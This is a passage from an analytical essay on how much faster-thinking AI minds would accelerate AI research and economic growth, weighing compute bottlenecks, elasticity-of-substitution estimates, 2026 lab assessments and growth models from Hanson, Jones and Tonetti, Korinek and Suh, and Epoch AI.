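Sceptics argue that extra thinking soon becomes useless if researchers can't test their ideas. Training a large model may take months on thousands of chips, and a researcher who thinks at 30 times human speed waits as long for the result as anyone else. Choosing better experiments helps only to a point. With a fixed amount of computing, a company can run only so many experiments, however many theories its researchers think of.

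Their opponents reply that a fast researcher can get more from the same chips by stopping failing runs early, finding bugs before a run starts, or testing ideas on a model a thousandth of the size. Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews conducted for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, in which researchers thought they would be only 40% slower with a tenth of their usual computing power. But those answers are guesses about a moderate cut, and much larger cuts could slow research far more if computing power is hard to replace.

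Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the amount of computing per employee grew enough to give an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that the two can easily replace each other.

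Their other calculation gave the opposite result. A model's designers may learn most from experiments close in size to the largest current models, so this calculation used the number of such experiments a company can afford. Those models have grown so much that each experiment became more expensive even as the price of computing fell. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

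Neither estimate is strong. The data include only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of how much computing each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

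They also repeated the analysis with different years, companies and prices. The first elasticity ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, and the second stayed near or below zero. In most versions, the two estimates therefore still fall on opposite sides of 1, but adjusting the price of computing moved the first slightly below it. The choice of what to count as an input still affects the results more than any of these changes.

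The answer also affects whether progress could run away after the first speed-up. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make progress ever faster with a fixed supply of chips, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, useful research effort has a limit, and progress could accelerate without end only if it would also have done so with a constant human staff, which they consider implausible.

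Tadepalli's more recent model gives a less pessimistic result with an elasticity below 1. It divides research into tasks and assumes that AI gradually takes over more of them. The elasticity between tasks ranges from 0 to 0.83, with a middle value of 0.61, based on earlier economic models and estimates. Progress accelerates without end if the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip both grow quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. If AI can soon do nearly everything, people hold it back less and less, even though no task can easily replace another.

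The 49% figure doesn't settle the dispute over experiments, because Tadepalli counts the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing their experiments need. The elasticity accounts for only about 2% of the model's uncertainty, but that share might change if the model included computing for experiments, the bottleneck that sceptics worry about most.

Tadepalli also criticises the standard equation for letting enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This objection applies more clearly to adding copies of a researcher than to speeding one up, because a sped-up student could fit ten years of study into less time, though that wouldn't make every student as good as Radford.

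In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) describes bottlenecks in a way that applies to any field of research. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks for machines and tasks for people. Improving the machines by 1% raises the pace of research by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of the budget, so the gain can never exceed 1%. That share falls as the machines improve, because the laboratory moves the money it saves to the tasks that still need people.

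Suppose machines do half the tasks in research as cheaply as people would, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. By Jones's formula, making the machines infinitely good at their half would make research four times as fast. If they did nine tenths of the tasks, research would become a hundred times as fast. These limits are higher than the two and ten times that Amdahl's law would give, because the laboratory can spend more on the remaining tasks. Spending more can buy more experiments at once, but it can't shorten a single experiment that has to run for a year. For a laboratory with very fast AI researchers, having AI take on one more kind of task may be worth more than making it even faster.

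### What laboratories measured in 2026

In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, although AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Amdahl's law explains how both things can be true. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes less than 1.4 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, so a company needs more research effort every year to keep progressing at the same rate. AI may have supplied some of that effort even if the trend stayed steady.

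Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic in November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links it to the company's faster launch schedule, but a company can launch models more often without making faster progress by releasing the same improvements in smaller steps. His statement may reflect a real change since October, but it is weaker evidence than the October assessment because it doesn't include a figure.

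METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

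Outsiders can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Even so, METR's estimate is more useful than a company's own announcement, because METR had access that other outsiders lack and had no product to sell.

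Both assessments could be right, since they covered different companies and used different comparisons of progress. Neither isolates the effect of faster thinking, because the AI systems at these companies are also numerous and increasingly capable. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, doubling the pace of software progress would take either researchers who think four times as fast or ten times as many researchers. A company could separate the effect of speed from that of numbers by giving agents similar research projects and the same computing power for experiments, and running some at standard speed and others in fast mode.

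### When the research needs serial years

Adding staff would speed up some fields of research much more than others. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this argument about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His 2022 essay, *A note about differential technological development*, distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research that needs serial time. For example, one person may take years to develop a new way of thinking about a problem before anyone else can build on it. Soares thought that much of alignment needed serial time. He therefore argued that work that brings advanced AI closer leaves fewer years for this research, and that a larger alignment staff can't make up for the lost time, even if the same work also helps with the parallel parts of alignment.

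Alignment may have a lower λ in the ideas equation than capabilities research does. If λ were 0.3 for alignment and 0.7 for capabilities, having 1,000 times as many researchers in each field would speed up alignment 8 times and capabilities 126 times. Making everyone think 1,000 times as fast would speed up both by the same factor if neither field had to wait for anything. Faster thinking might even favour alignment, because the theoretical parts of alignment need fewer large experiments than training new models does.

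These exponents are only illustrations, and nobody has measured how serial alignment research is. Some of it is testing models for bad behaviour, which is easy to divide among many agents. Other parts may have to wait until the relevant systems exist. Soares's argument is strongest for the remaining work, where progress depends on someone developing a new idea over a long time.

Fast AI researchers could in principle make up for a shortage of research time. At 50 times human speed, ten years of one researcher's thinking would take about ten weeks. But the developers would first have to trust an AI system to study whether AI systems can be trusted. If they wanted to check its reasoning themselves, they would have to read ten years of work at human speed.

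## What faster minds would do to the whole economy

Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at 1,000 times human speed and the emulation economy to double every few weeks, but he doesn't think the speed would explain much of the growth. *The Age of Em* calls the speed explanation one of several myths about what makes economies grow.

In ordinary production, a few fast minds can do the same work as many slower ones. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day, and a mind at human speed can assess 20 of them. The insurer could rent 500 minds at human speed or 50 minds at ten times the speed. Either workforce would clear all the claims, and both would cost the same if cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes. The fast minds would spend 2.4 minutes on each claim instead of 24, but claimants would still hear on the same day. An economist adding up the country's labour would count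 the two workforces as equal.

Faster minds have an advantage over more minds mainly in work that requires long chains of thought, which accounts for only about 2% of American pay, according to the estimate from pay data. Research is a larger exception, but Hanson expects innovation to matter less to emulations than to us, because their economy would grow mostly by adding workers and machines.

Fast growth could still be a reason to pay for faster minds, as Hanson notes in *Fast Em Bosses*. If the economy doubled every month, a software project that takes ten years at human speed would finish 120 doublings later, when nobody would want the product. At 1,000 times human speed, the project would take less than four days.

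### Labour that factories can make

Hanson's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) traces the faster growth to factories that can make labour as quickly as machines. It argues that every earlier economy depended on something people couldn't increase quickly. Foragers ran short of food, and their economy doubled about every 250,000 years. Farmers ran short of good land, and theirs doubled about every thousand years. Industrial economies double about every 15 years. They can build machines quickly, but skilled workers take decades to raise and train, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. An emulation is a computer file, so a factory that makes computers also makes workers.

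The mechanism is more convincing than Hanson's estimate of the doubling time, which he bases partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods and partly on earlier jumps in growth. By his figures, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 67 times faster with industry. Another jump of either size would give a doubling time of 3 to 12 weeks, but two jumps are too few to establish a trend.

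Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* tests the idea in a standard growth model, where output depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Machines that can replace people count as extra labour. If the human population grows by 1.5% a year and the price of computers halves every two years, the economy grows by 4.3% a year while these machines are too expensive to use, and by 45% a year once they are cheap enough. The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If jobs that only people can do keep a 5% share of output, the doubling time falls to 27 months. The model has no term for speed, so a machine that thinks ten times as fast counts as ten units of labour.

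Most of this jump depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the same equation would give growth of 4.3% with intelligent machines and 2.9% without them. That is partly because Hanson, who wanted a conservative estimate, assumed that doubling every input would less than double output.

The economist Bryan Caplan accepts that emulations would raise growth, but in *Hanson's Predictions* he takes "much faster" to mean a few extra percentage points a year. A commenter on Econlib (2016) replied that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a site with a network connection, and that factories could plausibly double the supply of these in a month. This is a fair point about what emulations need to run, but it is less persuasive about the rest of the economy, such as farms, ports and hospitals.

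### The most that unlimited thinking could add

Extra thinking is worth less when other inputs stay scarce. The constant-elasticity formula that economists use for research also applies to a whole economy. If thinking earns a share s of all income, and the amount of thinking rises k times while everything else stays fixed, output is multiplied by

((1−s) + s × k^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other inputs. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

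1/((1−s) + s/k).

This is Amdahl's law with a share of income in place of a share of time. If thinking has a 30% share of income, even an unlimited amount of it multiplies output by only 1/0.7, a gain of 43%. The table gives the multiple of present output for other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
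| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.75 | 1.69 | 2.24 | 2.57 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.98 | 7.94 | none |

At an elasticity of 1, every doubling of thinking raises output by 23%, however much thinking the economy already has. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase in thinking gives most of the possible gain in output.

These limits assume that nobody changes jobs. If machines did all the thinking, the people and equipment that used to do it could move to other work. If they were as productive there as those already there, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 1.43 to 2.04. Many people would be less productive in their new jobs, as many accountants would be in nursing, so the true figure should lie between the two.

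The evidence mostly points to an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, review studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They cite a meta-analysis that supports an average of 0.3, and two recent papers that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. They argue that this elasticity must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also replace workers by changing which tasks machines do.

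Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the elasticity were above 1, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper and more plentiful.

None of these studies measures how easily thinking can replace other inputs, and their results reflect how people worked at the time. A firm with a thousand times as much thinking might redesign its products to need fewer parts or less transport, which would make the elasticity higher over decades than over a year or two. An elasticity of 0.5 is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that it would hold after such a large change.

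### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity between them is below 1. In their model, even if the economy could do every task but one without limit, its output would still depend on how much of the remaining task it could do. As an example, Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices (a standard calculation with tables of numbers) extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

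Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If machines became infinitely good at everything software now does, Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with their preferred 0.3. They estimate that all the work someone could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of output. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, and more than triple it with 0.75.

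Much larger gains come from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Machines have improved faster than people, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. By this reasoning, making a mind faster achieves relatively little in a job it already does, and more when the speed makes a new job possible, as it did for weather forecasting.

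The 87% figure depends heavily on how quickly firms automated tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when tasks were automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum by which machines must have improved faster than people to fit the data falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their simulations of the future also vary widely. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so at that point the model no longer describes a possible economy. If people always have to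 do 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the simulation sets at 0.5% a year.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fast simulation is too slow. It responds to a version of the simulation in which growth reached 13% by 2040, and expects at least 30% because it thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* more specifically criticizes the model for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, when real researchers could concentrate on whatever was holding the economy back. If fast minds found that electricians were the scarcest workers, they could develop robots to do the wiring. This would weaken the bottlenecks, although the robots would still need to be built and tested.

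### Tasks ranked by computation

Whether the bottlenecks ever disappear depends on whether some tasks always remain too hard for machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the number of arithmetic operations a machine needs to do the task. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises steadily over time. If task complexity has no limit, people always have some work that machines can't do. If it does, perhaps because a human brain can only do so much computation, machines eventually do everything.

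With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, their simulations give very different results.

| Scenario | What happens to output | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on complexity, steady automation | Grows about 2% a year | Rise along with output |
| Limit on complexity, full automation in 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Limit on complexity, full automation in 5 years | The same jump in growth, but earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
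| No limit, but a burst of automation at the start | Held back later by the remaining tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people, because there may be more workers than those tasks need. The surplus workers then compete with machines, and all workers earn what a machine would. With the capital in Korinek and Suh's starting economy, this would happen once machines could do 82% of tasks. Building more machines postpones the collapse, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the collapse leaves wages at about 36% of their starting level.

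The 18% growth rate follows from the chosen numbers. Each year, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output, a tenth of the capital wears out, and households save according to assumed preferences. Less productive machines would give slower growth. Adding an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, also changes the result. If minerals have a 10% share, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even when complexity has no limit.

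Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by the total computation it requires, not by its serial depth. Checking 78 contracts and tracing one fault through 20 rounds of analysis could require the same number of operations. In their model, both tasks would then be automated at the same time, though extra processors would speed up only the contract checks. A task can therefore fall below the model's threshold for automation and still take too long to be worth doing. The model is useful for studying what happens as machines take over more work, but it can't show what extra serial speed is worth.

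### Ordinary work or research

Speed would matter more if most of AI's value came from research than if it came from the rest of the economy, where more copies usually work as well as faster ones. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of the value will come from the rest of the economy.

American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes around 0.2 percentage points of this to research paid for by private firms and another 0.2 to public research, or about a fifth in total. Investment in machines and buildings accounted for around half, and better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge for much of the rest. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% increase in labour raises output about five times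 as much as a 1% increase in research.

Epoch AI also thinks that it will be hard to automate research before other work. It judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do need only abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using microscopes. An AI system that could do all of these could also do many ordinary jobs. Pure mathematics is an exception, as the Navier–Stokes proof showed, but most sciences need laboratories.

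Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI all put more weight on research. Altman expects AI's effect on science to surpass everything else. One argument for this view is that the historical figures understate research's contribution, because its benefits spread to firms that didn't pay for it. Epoch AI replies that even if research caused all productivity growth, estimates from an influential paper imply that extra research spending would raise output only about half as much as extra labour. But it accepts that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points a year to growth.

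*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* responds to Epoch AI differently. Today's technology couldn't multiply the world's factories and machines by ten within a decade at any reasonable cost. But economic theory sets no limit on how productive new machines can be, so research might first discover much better ways of making them. Past spending is weak evidence about this possibility, because no country has ever had research that moved so much faster than its construction industry.

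Epoch AI has the better evidence on how automation would pay off at first, since firms already know what most ordinary jobs are worth. The case for research is stronger over longer periods, but it depends on discoveries that nobody can yet describe. The dispute affects how much more buyers would pay for faster minds than for more copies. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours doubts that copies could speed up research without limit, and compares adding more and more researchers to crowding engineers around one assembly line.

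### Three illustrations

The scenarios below combine the limits from waiting and scarce inputs. Their figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that thinking starts with a 30% share of income, that the number of minds stays the same while all of them speed up, and that a mind does nothing else while it waits. "Physical economy" means everything except thinking, including buildings, machines and manual work. Its growth in these scenarios is in addition to any that would have happened anyway.

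| | Cautious | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Waiting share | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Growth of the physical economy | none | 50% | 100% |
| Thinking done per day | 1.8 times | 4.8 times | 19.6 times |
| Output | 1.16 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |

In the cautious scenario, minds that think ten times as fast make the world 16% richer. Half of their time originally went to waiting, which faster thinking doesn't shorten, so they finish less than twice as much work. The rest of the economy can't make full use of the extra work.

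Most of the fast scenario's large advantage in output comes from assumptions other than speed. The next table gives output for each speed under each set of assumptions.

| Assumptions | 10 times the speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Middle | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| Fast | 2.90 | 3.79 | 3.97 |

Raising thinking speed from 10 to 1,000 times human speed adds 2% to output under the cautious assumptions and 37% under the fast ones. Switching from the cautious to the fast assumptions multiplies output by 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the speed. Part of that increase comes from the larger physical economy, which would raise output by 62% under the fast assumptions even if nobody thought any faster.

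Minds that switched to other work while they waited would produce larger gains. If they lost no time to waiting, the gain in the cautious scenario would be 37% instead of 16%. But copies could supply the same extra thinking, so these tables mostly measure the value of more thought, and only partly the value of having it sooner.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

All the gains in these tables happen once. If the change took ten years, it would add about 1.5% a year to growth in the cautious scenario, 7% in the middle one and 15% in the fast one. Growth would return to its old rate in the eleventh year, though people living through the fast scenario might have thought the change was permanent. They would then have four times the income they would otherwise have had.

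Faster research usually has a temporary effect on growth too, although it lasts longer. Jones and Tonetti use a value from earlier work that corresponds to a β of 3 in the equation for ideas, which means new ideas quickly get harder to find. Suppose technology was improving by 1% a year when all researchers permanently became ten times as productive. It would improve by 10% in the first year, but the rate would then fall. After ten years, technology would be about 50% more advanced than it would otherwise have been, and this lead would eventually level off with technology 2.2 times as advanced. Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps rising faster than before, for example because the income from better technology keeps funding more or faster researchers.

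Machines that can make more of themselves offer a more direct route to lasting growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. In their simplest case with a fixed amount of land and a constant human workforce, the long-run growth rate is

the growth rate of technology / (1 − the share of inputs the economy can produce).

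Today the economy can produce capital, which makes up about a third of its inputs, but not workers. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines could do all the work and land made up 5% of inputs, the economy could produce the other 95%, and the same improvement in technology would make output grow by 20% a year. Speed of thought doesn't appear in this equation either, which supports Hanson's claim.

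The 20% figure is also based on the assumption that machines do physical work. If fast minds only did office work, the economy would still depend on its supply of builders, drivers and nurses. Even with free labour, factories take time to produce more factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on how fast factories could multiply using today's methods, moderately lowered its estimated growth rates in May 2026 after using more realistic figures for robots and computers.

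Scarce materials might slow growth further. A commenter on the series calculated that extracting as much gold and silver from common rock as the world produces today would cost more than the whole economy's output. Trammell and Korinek are less worried about resources in general, because people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

Faster minds could still raise growth permanently if thinking took up much of the time between one generation of factories and the next. Suppose a group of automated factories can build a second group of the same size, which takes a year to design and a year to construct. The economy would double every two years, growing by 41% a year. If the designers thought 1,000 times as fast and never had to wait for tests, each generation would take little more than a year and growth would be close to 100% a year.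 Extra designers couldn't match this if each step of the design depended on the one before. But if each group of factories copied the last, it would need hardly any new design, and the growth rate would depend almost entirely on the speed of construction.
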